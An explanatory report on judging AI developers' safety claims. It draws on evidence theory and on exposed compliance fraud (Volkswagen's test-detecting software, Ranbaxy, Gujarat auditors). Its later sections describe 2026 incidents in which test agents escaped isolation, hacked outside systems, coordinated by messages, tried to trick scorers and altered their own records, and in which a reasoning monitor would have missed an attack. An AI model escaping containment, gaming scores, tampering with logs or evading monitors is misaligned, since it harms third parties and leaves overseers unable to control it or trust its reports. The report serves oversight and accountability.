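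The analysts were also impressed by how much detail Curveball gave. Tucker argues that detail from a single source should have the opposite effect, because a more specific story is less likely to be true before anyone checks it. Detail becomes valuable when independent sources agree on it. If two people who have never communicated each say a seven-digit number, the chance that the numbers match by luck is one in ten million, so a match is strong evidence of a common origin even if neither person is reliable. On a yes-or-no question, it takes seven people guessing at random to bring the chance that they all say "yes" below 1%. Two evaluators who both report that a safeguard "passed" therefore give weaker evidence than two who separately find the same obscure way around it.

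### When varied evidence confirms less

In philosophy, the idea that independence helps is called the variety-of-evidence thesis. According to this thesis, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than evidence that is all alike, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) showed in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* that the thesis has exceptions.

In their model, nobody knows whether an instrument is reliable. With probability *r* it is reliable and always reports the truth. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a favourable report with a fixed probability *a* whatever the truth. Two favourable reports from different instruments have the advantage of independence. When both come from the same instrument, the repetition makes it less likely that the instrument is a randomiser, which raises confidence in both reports. For repeated tests of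 the same point, two favourable reports give stronger support if they come from one instrument rather than two when (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is more than one half. This happens when an instrument is probably unreliable but, if so, would rarely give a favourable report.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to modelling an unreliable source as a randomiser. He treats it as systematically biased, so that it gives the same answer every time. A second report from the same source then adds nothing, and two independent sources always give stronger support than one. These likelihood ratios for two favourable reports, which assume that the instruments test the hypothesis directly, show that the difference is large.

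| Where the two reports come from | *r* = 0.2, *a* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5, *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent instruments | 12.25 | 9 |
| One instrument that randomises if unreliable | 26 | 5 |
| One instrument that always gives the same answer if unreliable | 3.5 | 3 |

Claveau's assumption seems to fit an overseer reading safety documents better. Neither a developer with an interest in the answer nor a filter that someone has switched off gives random answers. Faults in safety tests also tend to produce reassuring results. For example, a broken attack script finds no jailbreaks, and a disconnected log records no incidents. The exception that Bovens and Hartmann found is more plausible for demonstrations of ability. If a model completes a hard task twice in the same test environment, a fault is a less likely explanation, because most faults would make it fail.

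Other exceptions survive Claveau's change. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier consider a source that is probably reliable (0.75) and a hypothesis that starts at 0.50. The source tests for something that would hold with probability 0.33 if the hypothesis were true and 0.01 if it were false. A favourable report raises the hypothesis to 0.79. The source then reports favourably on a different consequence, just as rare, and the hypothesis falls to 0.67. Two rare findings in a row suggest that the source reports favourably whatever the truth, and the probability of that bias rises from 0.08 to 0.39 after the first report and 0.67 after the second. Repeating the original test would have left the hypothesis at 0.79.

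Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". They also find that when sources are partly independent, a little more independence can sometimes reduce confirmation. In *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, Landes (2020) disputes the measure of partial independence behind results of this kind. He argues that this measure is inconsistent, and that the extra exceptions in Claveau's earlier model disappear with a simpler one. His criticism does not apply to the example above, which involves no partial independence.

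Osimani and Landes, in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), use a more realistic model in which reliable sources sometimes make mistakes and biased ones lean towards a favourable answer without always giving it. They are motivated partly by sponsorship bias, the tendency of results to suit whoever paid for them. They still find cases in which evidence from one source confirms more than evidence from two. The thesis is therefore not always true, but an overseer can reasonably keep it as a default and look for an exception when a source would rarely have given good news by mistake.

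Another way to deal with a doubtful source, besides adding a second one, is to calibrate it. Bovens and Hartmann discuss calibration, which means trying an instrument on cases with known answers, as an archaeologist might try a dating technique on objects with dates carved into them. An AI evaluator could run its test on a safeguard it had deliberately broken. This would help estimate the chance that a broken safeguard passes (0.20 in the worked example), which is otherwise mostly guesswork.

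### How sources on AI come to depend on each other

For Claveau and Grenier, two pieces of evidence are varied if most of the reasons why one might be unreliable do not apply to the other. Their examples of shared reasons include the same research team, the same apparatus and the same flawed assumptions. In AI, there are at least four common ways for supposedly separate sources to share their errors:

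- Shared benchmarks. If the answers to a public test have leaked into a model's training data, every evaluator who uses that test will get an inflated score. Two evaluators who have the same AI model grade their transcripts will also share its blind spots.
- Access arranged by the developer. A developer may choose who gets in, for how long, with which tools and with which documents. Evaluators with quite different methods can then all miss the same thing. A second team reviewing Anthropic's August report from the same file as METR's would have had the same gaps.
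- The same model version. Evaluators who all test an early snapshot cannot see what changed before release. And if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, that can mislead all of its testers at once.
- The same quoted document. A news article, a think-tank paper and a legislator's briefing may all take a number from one system card. They count as one source for that number, however many people repeat it, and the same is true of regulators who rely on one file.

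How dependent two sources are varies with the claim. If two evaluators use different methods to test the same early snapshot of a model, their results may be nearly independent evidence of whether that snapshot can help someone make a weapon. But both evaluators could be wrong about the released model for the same reason, if the developer changed something after the snapshot. An overseer can rarely put a number on this dependence, like the 0.8 in the worked example, but can ask what would have made the first source wrong and whether it would have made the second wrong too.

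## How was false self-reported compliance exposed in other industries?

Carmakers, drug companies and factories have reported on their own compliance for decades, and in some cases others later discovered how inaccurate the reports were. Volkswagen deceived American regulators about its diesel cars, and the drug maker Ranbaxy made false statements to them about its medicines. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists measured how often environmental auditors falsely passed the factories that paid them, and then changed who paid the auditors.

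### Volkswagen's diesel cars

To sell a car model in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). California has its own regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB). The manufacturer's application includes results from a published laboratory test, in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The manufacturer must also describe every device that adjusts the emission controls. The EPA does not certify cars with a "defeat device", which is one that weakens the controls in ordinary driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine.

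Volkswagen's applications for certificates included a signed statement that all vehicles "have been tested in accordance with good engineering practice", and regulators issued the certificates based on what its employees wrote. Volkswagen later agreed that supervisors had realised by about 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that both met the new American limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx) and attracted enough customers, so they had software written to cheat the test. This account is in the statement of facts attached to its plea agreement with the Justice Department.

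*Text of the Second Superseding Indictment charging six VW executives and employees* (2017), reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, describes software that recognised the test's standard sequence of speeds and ran the emission controls fully until the test ended. On the road it switched to a mode with much weaker controls, and NOx emissions sometimes rose to 35 times the limit. The test results in an application could therefore be accurate, but the application was still deceptive because the results gave a false impression of emissions in other driving and the list of devices omitted the software.

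The people who made the discovery had expected good results. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, wanted to show European legislators that low NOx emissions were feasible, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the emissions research centre at West Virginia University. The ICCT commissioned the centre to test diesel cars sold in America. The award was about $69,000, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

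Between March and May 2013 the researchers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them over five routes in California, on motorways, in cities and in the hills. They also took two of the cars to CARB's own laboratory for the official test. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these NOx results without naming the manufacturers:

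| Car | Official laboratory test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Vehicle B | Under half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Vehicle C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit in the hills |

Vehicles A and B were Volkswagens, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed.

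A broken car or a very demanding route could have caused high emissions on the road. But the researchers had checked all three cars for fault codes, and a car with a broken catalyst would normally do badly in the laboratory too. They had also started the road tests with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions. Vehicle C's mostly good results also show that a diesel car could pass the road test. If every car had failed, the researchers could have concluded little about any one of them.

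Testers also drove Vehicle B nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. On flat stretches with the cruise control on, however, its emissions were below the limit, so a tester who drove only on level motorway might have reported that the car complied.

Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars and did not allege cheating. It took the regulators to turn the discrepancy into a finding, and that took much longer than the tests:

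- In March 2014 Volkswagen learned of the results (Automotive Fleet). The university submitted its report in May.
- In December 2014 the company gave notice of a voluntary recall.
- On 3 September 2015, after the EPA and CARB had demanded an explanation, Volkswagen engineers admitted to CARB that they had used a defeat device. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* describes it as a second engine calibration intended to run only during certification tests.
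- On 18 September the EPA issued a formal notice of violation.
- On 2 November it alleged that some larger, 3-litre diesels from model years 2014 to 2016 had defeat devices too. On 19 November company officials said that the problem affected all 3-litre models back to 2009, according to EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015).

The September admission was therefore true but incomplete. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017. It had agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over about 590,000 vehicles, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

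Earlier checks failed because they repeated the test that the software could recognise. The EPA tested a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory, and manufacturers tested cars already in use, but neither found a problem. A pass in CARB's laboratory was almost no evidence that a car was clean, because a car with the cheating software would have passed too (a likelihood ratio close to 1). An auditor would still have ranked that evidence near the top, since the laboratory was independent, skilled and tested the car directly. Evaluators may face the same problem with an AI model that recognises tests.

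Some people inside the company knew about the software. The indictment alleges that employees voiced concerns about it in 2006. It also alleges that in 2012, after the software apparently caused hardware failures, engineers explained it to two senior managers, who told them to destroy the document they had used. None of this reached the American regulators before the road tests.

### Ranbaxy's drug data

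Ranbaxy, an Indian manufacturer of generic drugs, sold its products in the United States, where companies must file data on their drugs with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and report any that fall short of their specifications. In 2008 the FDA banned about 30 of Ranbaxy's drugs after finding manufacturing deficiencies at Indian plants. In 2009 it accused the company of falsifying data and test results in its drug applications, and stopped reviewing drugs made at a plant in northern India (Business Standard).

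Dinesh Thakur, the company's director of research information and project management, was the main witness. He said he told management first and went to the authorities when it failed to correct the problems. One of his lawyers told the Associated Press that Thakur was the original source of the information behind the government's earlier actions (*Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*, 2013). Thakur also sued on the government's behalf under an American law that gives successful whistleblowers part of the money recovered. The case number in *Ranbaxy Settlement Signals Expansion of FCA Actions against Generic Drug Manufacturers* dates the suit to 2007.

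The court kept the suit sealed until 13 May 2013, when Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. According to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013), the company admitted that it had:

- made and distributed adulterated drugs from two plants, at Paonta Sahib and Dewas (in American law, "adulterated" includes drugs made without the required quality controls)
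- failed to file required reports
- made material false statements to the FDA, which accounted for four of the seven counts

It paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims. The parent company replied that the conduct was several years old and that its current management had cooperated fully.

Thakur received about $48.6 million, so he had a large financial interest in being believed. An overseer who had only his word would have had to consider that interest, just as auditors consider the motives of a third party who answers a confirmation request. But Thakur could tell the FDA where to look, and the FDA could inspect the factories. The inspection findings and the guilty plea support much of his account but don't prove all of it, because the civil settlement resolved allegations without a trial.

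The process was slow even with an insider's help. The civil claims covered April 2003 to September 2010, and People Matters' *Ranbaxy settles US suits, to pay fines of $500 million* reports that the investigation lasted eight years. While the suit was sealed, others who relied on Ranbaxy's data could see the FDA's public actions but not Thakur's allegations.

A large part of the dispute over Ranbaxy was whether the company had run the tests it reported. An outside laboratory could have bought its tablets and analysed them, much as the researchers in West Virginia tested Volkswagens, and might have found a substandard batch. But a good tablet doesn't show that the company ran the reported tests. The evidence for that was in its factories and records, which only staff and inspectors could access. The evidence for many procedure claims in a system card is also inside the company.

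### Gujarat's environmental auditors

Ranbaxy and Volkswagen misled regulators directly, whereas factories in Gujarat were checked by supposedly independent auditors. Since 1996, a court order has required factories there with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution control board.

The scheme required auditors to have relevant degrees and get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the board strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants chose the auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements. *Truth-telling by third-party audits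 and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for the funder by the economists who studied the scheme, says that several auditors with the best reputations had cut back their auditing because they could not do accurate work at a profit.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's cooperation. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that qualified for the audits they studied. For 2009 and 2010 they left 240 plants, the control group, under the old rules. For the other 233, chosen at random, they made four changes:

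1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how close an auditor's readings were to the repeat measurements. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

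Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of control plants, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. This let the team compare reports with reality under both arrangements. The percentages below follow from its regression estimates for eight pollutants:

| | Plant chooses and pays | Random assignment, central pay and repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
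| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| False passes (the difference) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new arrangement thus cut false passes by about 80%. The old one did worst on particulates, a dangerous air pollutant. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59% were.

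These figures also show roughly how informative an auditor's pass was. If auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit, then under the old arrangement they passed about 65% of the readings that were over it, which gives a pass a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. That is close to the figure for the developer's own word in the worked example above. Under the new arrangement they passed about 14% of the readings over the limit, which gives a ratio of about 7. The ratio of 7 is probably too high, because pollution varies from day to day and some honest errors in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Even so, a pass became far more informative, although the auditors used the same equipment and procedures.

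The treatment plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's, a reduction given as 28% in the team's later summary of the experiment. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of penalties from the regulator. The effect on air pollution was small and statistically uncertain, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Part of the average effect comes from extreme readings at a few control plants. Capping those readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the team had evidence from other samples that the readings were genuine.

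### Who chooses and pays the checker

The researchers assigned plants at random, so the experiment is good evidence that the four changes together caused the improvement. It can't show how much each change contributed, because every treated plant got all four. An overseer therefore can't cite it as proof that central payment alone makes auditors honest.

Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. So the result doesn't come from better auditors joining the scheme, or from the extra income alone, which a firm could have spent on better work for all its clients.

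The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution at treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began in the second year. This suggests that the pay had a separate effect, but only if nothing else changed for those plants then. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at control plants after a repeat check on one of their clients, perhaps because they realised those plants could be checked too.

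Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will get more work, whoever pays. And a plant can pay its assigned auditor on the side if nobody repeats the measurements. This seems plausible, though the experiment did not test it.

In a separate part of the study, the team roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year. In the preliminary results, inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The economists attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a sanction.

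For AI, the closest counterpart to the old arrangement is an outside evaluator whom the developer selects and pays. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through individual contracts, whose terms are rarely public, and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. They recommend disclosing auditors' financial ties, using standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgently exploring other ways to pay auditors.

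The size of the effect in Gujarat may not carry over to AI. Gujarat's auditors competed on price for routine work that almost nobody read, while the evaluators of leading AI models are few and publish under their own names. They have more reputation to lose, but each also has fewer possible clients. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on them. Until someone does, an overseer has reason to ask separately who chooses the evaluator, how it is paid and how likely its tests are to be repeated, and to be wary of an evaluator described as independent on the basis of only one of these.

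### Would closer reading have helped?

| | Volkswagen | Ranbaxy | Gujarat auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exposed the falsehood | Road tests by outsiders, then regulators' questions | An insider, then inspections | Repeat measurements |
| Time before exposure | About nine years, from the plan in 2006 to the admission in 2015 | About six years, from the start of the civil claims period in 2003 to the FDA's accusation in 2009 | Up to 13 years, from the start of the scheme in 1996 |
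| Who could reach the evidence | Anyone with a car and the right instruments | Staff and inspectors | Anyone allowed into the plant |
| Visible in the documents? | No | Perhaps, but that is not how it came out | Partly, across many reports |

Reading Volkswagen's applications more carefully would not have revealed the missing device, because the test results were real and an incomplete list of devices looks the same as a complete one. At most, an engineer might have wondered how the company had met such a difficult limit. Invented data can sometimes be detected from the numbers themselves, for instance if they are too regular, but as far as is known, Ranbaxy's was exposed through Thakur and the inspectors.

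In the Gujarat reports, auditors put 73% of particulate readings in the narrow band between three quarters of the limit and the limit. No single report would have looked odd, but anyone who plotted them all would have seen the cluster. It could have had an innocent explanation, since plants might have been cleaning up just enough to comply, or the board might have set the limit where most plants could meet it. The repeat measurements ruled out both explanations, because only 19% of them fell in the same band. By reading the reports closely, the board could have learned that something deserved a check, but not which reports were false.

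An overseer of AI could look for similar patterns across system cards, such as scores that repeatedly fall just below the threshold for stricter safeguards. But there are so few models, and their tests differ so much, that only a very strong pattern would count as good evidence.

### The cases nobody knows about

Volkswagen, Ranbaxy, Wirecard, Boeing's 737 MAX and the robotaxi company Cruise are a biased sample. They include only deceptions that someone exposed, and honest reports that passed a check rarely make the news. An overseer therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often companies report falsely. They also can't be used to determine which detection channel catches the most fraud, because they leave out the frauds that each channel missed.

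The durations have the same bias because they include only deceptions that someone discovered. Volkswagen's took nine years to discover and Ranbaxy's took six, but others may have lasted longer or may still be going on.

Wider testing helps only if the sample isn't chosen based on suspicion or on who is willing to share data. The ICCT (2014) later combined road tests of 15 diesel cars over 97 trips, compared with three cars in West Virginia's study. But third parties, most of which had a stake in the new European rules, supplied the European results, so the cars were not a random selection.

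The Gujarat experiment comes closest to measuring the rate of false reporting, because the team started from every eligible plant in two regions, including those nobody suspected. But around 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the 29-point figure covers only readings that auditors submitted. To get a comparable figure for AI developers, an overseer would have to check a random sample of claims, including ones nobody doubts.

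## Where have AI developers' safety documents fallen short?

The record for AI developers also includes only cases that came to light. Most of the well-documented ones date from 2026 and concern OpenAI or Anthropic. Some statements were false when the developer made them, some were incomplete, and some went out of date when new evidence arrived. In other cases a developer did not carry out a commitment, or critics say it didn't and the developer disputes this. These labels describe the statements, not the motives behind them. California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, but no court has ruled on that. The other cases look like mistakes or disagreements.

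### Late and missing system cards

In 2025, critics usually complained that readers had no document to check. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and published a model card (its name for a system card) about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. These cards were voluntary, so the companies risked little except criticism.

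That changed at the start of 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, often called SB 53, took effect. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). After SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, launched Grok 4.5 in July, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that the company may have broken the law by not publishing transparency documents, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. This is the group's interpretation of the law, not a regulator's finding.

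### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project made a more detailed charge, about OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI published the framework in May to meet California's law and the European Union's code of practice. It covers four categories of severe risk: cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For every category except manipulation, OpenAI described three tiers of model capability.

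The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. Forlini also reports that the system cards do not mention the tiers. The cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra instead give results under the Preparedness Framework, an older set of rules that OpenAI wrote for its own use. Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity comes from that framework.

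The omission matters little for cyber offence, because "Critical" means roughly what Tier 3 means in the newer framework, so readers can guess the missing tier. It matters more for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk. A Tier 2 model does long and complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. An overseer would want to know whether OpenAI thinks Astra can do that. OpenAI did report in its safety overview that Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as circumventing controls, but that result compares how the two models tend to behave, while the tiers are about what a model could do.

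OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how the company's practices fit specific legal requirements.

In the framework, OpenAI never clearly promised to print a tier in every system card. It committed to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and to publishing details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting". It also called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. But OpenAI wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category before it accepts the remaining risk, so somebody at the company should have considered one for Astra.

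The cards are therefore incomplete, and it is disputed whether OpenAI failed to carry out a commitment. An overseer could resolve much of the dispute by asking for Astra's loss-of-control assessment and its date.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, two months before the Midas Project's charge, OpenAI lost control of some of its models during testing. OpenAI measures hacking ability with certain safeguards switched off, so the results reflect everything a model can do. Safety then depends heavily on isolating the tests from the internet. That isolation failed, and models running as agents (carrying out long tasks without supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

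OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that includes several earlier warnings:

- On 26 May, agents in training obtained internet access that they were not supposed to have. Around the same time an internal team saw some of this activity, and saw agents leaving messages for one another.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that they did not need to stop the test.
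- On 5 July, after another alert, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made changes, and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents began reaching the internet again by a different route. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.
- On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems. It informed Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July.

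So the belief that these tests were isolated was false for at least eleven days in July, and OpenAI had evidence of similar failures almost eight weeks before it disclosed the attack. Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The software developer Simon Willison points out that on 16 July Hugging Face published a notice about an attack by an AI system it could not identify.

OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It said the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how significant the agents' messages were. It also stressed that the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype it never intended to release, and that the tests lacked the protections it uses in its products.

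California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of deceptive safety claims, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while it "ignored or missed" signs of escape. OpenAI's own dates support the allegation that it missed signs. The state would still have to prove what OpenAI promised and that the promise was misleading.

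The two accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its report, OpenAI wrote that it detected the activity itself, contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials, and then made the connection. Both could be partly right if that first contact revealed the link, but this is still disputed.

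The model's danger rating is also disputed. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), the founder of the Midas Project argues that on a plain reading the models had already reached the "Critical" cyber level. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had. It first rated a model "Critical" in September, so if the critics are right, it had been running such a model internally for weeks without the rating. California's reporting rules did not settle any of this because they did not cover the incident, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

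### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI let outsiders examine the attack while its own inquiry was still running. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Their 91-page report came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

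In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They confirm that OpenAI's research prototype carried out most of the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on that model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the activity was outside their task.

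The investigators also give a somewhat different reason for the agents' actions. According to OpenAI's report, agents went to Hugging Face because it might hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. These agents mostly seemed to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. This matters to an overseer because system cards report scores from tests like these.

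Some agents also altered the records of their own actions. The investigators found small, easily spotted changes in about 7% of the transcripts but could not rule out subtler ones. The models being tested had therefore bypassed some of the controls an auditor would want before trusting these records.

The investigation has important limits:

- **Scope.** OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The warnings in May, the later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards and its handling of the incident were all out of scope.
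- **Data.** The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they ended up with about 1,300 and a substantially revised report. They could not run the main model.
- **AI analysis.** The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It made errors, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early figure. The team could not exclude the possibility that it had misled them deliberately.
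- **Influence.** OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators believe it removed nothing else important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

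Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it. Their work is good corroboration of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Hugging Face, which has its own records, also gives 13 July as the day it cut the agents off. But the public has only OpenAI's account and the state's allegations on the questions most relevant to OpenAI's oversight, such as who saw the warnings in May and June and why the tests continued.

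### Anthropic's tests with open internet access

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start searching the transcripts of 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, explains that Anthropic had told the models in its instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the test environment, built by an outside company called Irregular, was connected to the open internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and wrote that neither had known about the connection. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred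 rows of real data.

The earliest of these three incidents happened in April, so the mistake had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published. A spokesperson for Irregular told Axios that Irregular was conducting its own investigation and appreciated Anthropic's transparency (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

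Six weeks later, on 9 September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that corrected its July account in several ways.

Anthropic's count of incidents was incomplete because the AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered these runs in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR, and found a fourth incident among them, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It dated from January, which doubled the known length of the problem to about six months. Casar, a congressman, had therefore been right to ask what the 141,006 runs covered. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as severe.

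In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation. That explanation was partly false. Researchers tested it by restarting the models from points in the original transcripts and changing the evidence they were shown. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change Claude Mythos 5's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the history were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

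Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, so the operational part of the July explanation stands. But it regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic said in July that its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped its attack unprompted after identifying the target as real. When researchers reran the incident from various points, the model kept attacking in most runs. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

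The incidents also show a gap in Anthropic's earlier system cards. These described milder versions of this behaviour, but Anthropic says its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". In its defence, it says the models kept to the exercises they had been given, did not coordinate with each other and did not hide what they did. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents reported in July, but a new type of monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

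The four incidents do not include one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet in that case, after the testers had deliberately given it access.

Anthropic announced in September that METR would investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information, which is broader access than OpenAI allowed. It runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. METR appears not to have published any findings by early December 2026, though it has since released work on other subjects involving Anthropic, including *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For now, Anthropic's account of why its models behaved this way has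 no independent confirmation.

### Which claims failed most often

The table sorts the 2026 cases by type of claim. It includes Anthropic's February risk report, which overlooked the contractor platforms without biological-weapon filters.

| Claim or expectation | Type | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February report covered the places where risk could arise | Completeness | Incomplete |
| Anthropic's July account included all the incidents | Completeness | Incomplete |
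| Anthropic's earlier system cards showed how severe this misbehaviour could be | Completeness | Incomplete |
| Anthropic's tests ran without internet access | Procedure | False |
| OpenAI applied its risk tiers to new models | Procedure | Disputed |
| SpaceXAI published the documents required for Grok 4.5 | Procedure | Disputed |
| Anthropic's incidents were mainly operational failures | Internal | Partly false |
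| OpenAI kept its tests under constant oversight | Internal | Disputed |
| Anthropic's research model can recognise a real target and stop | Capability | Out of date |
| OpenAI's research prototype was below the "Critical" cyber level | Capability | Disputed |
| OpenAI's isolation kept its models off the internet | Safeguard | False |
| The risk in February was "very low" | Overall risk | False, by Anthropic's later rating |

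Completeness claims failed most often among the cases that the developer concedes. If disputed cases are included, procedure claims failed just as often. Adding or removing one case would change the order, and so would dividing up the incidents differently, since five of the twelve rows come from a single episode at Anthropic.

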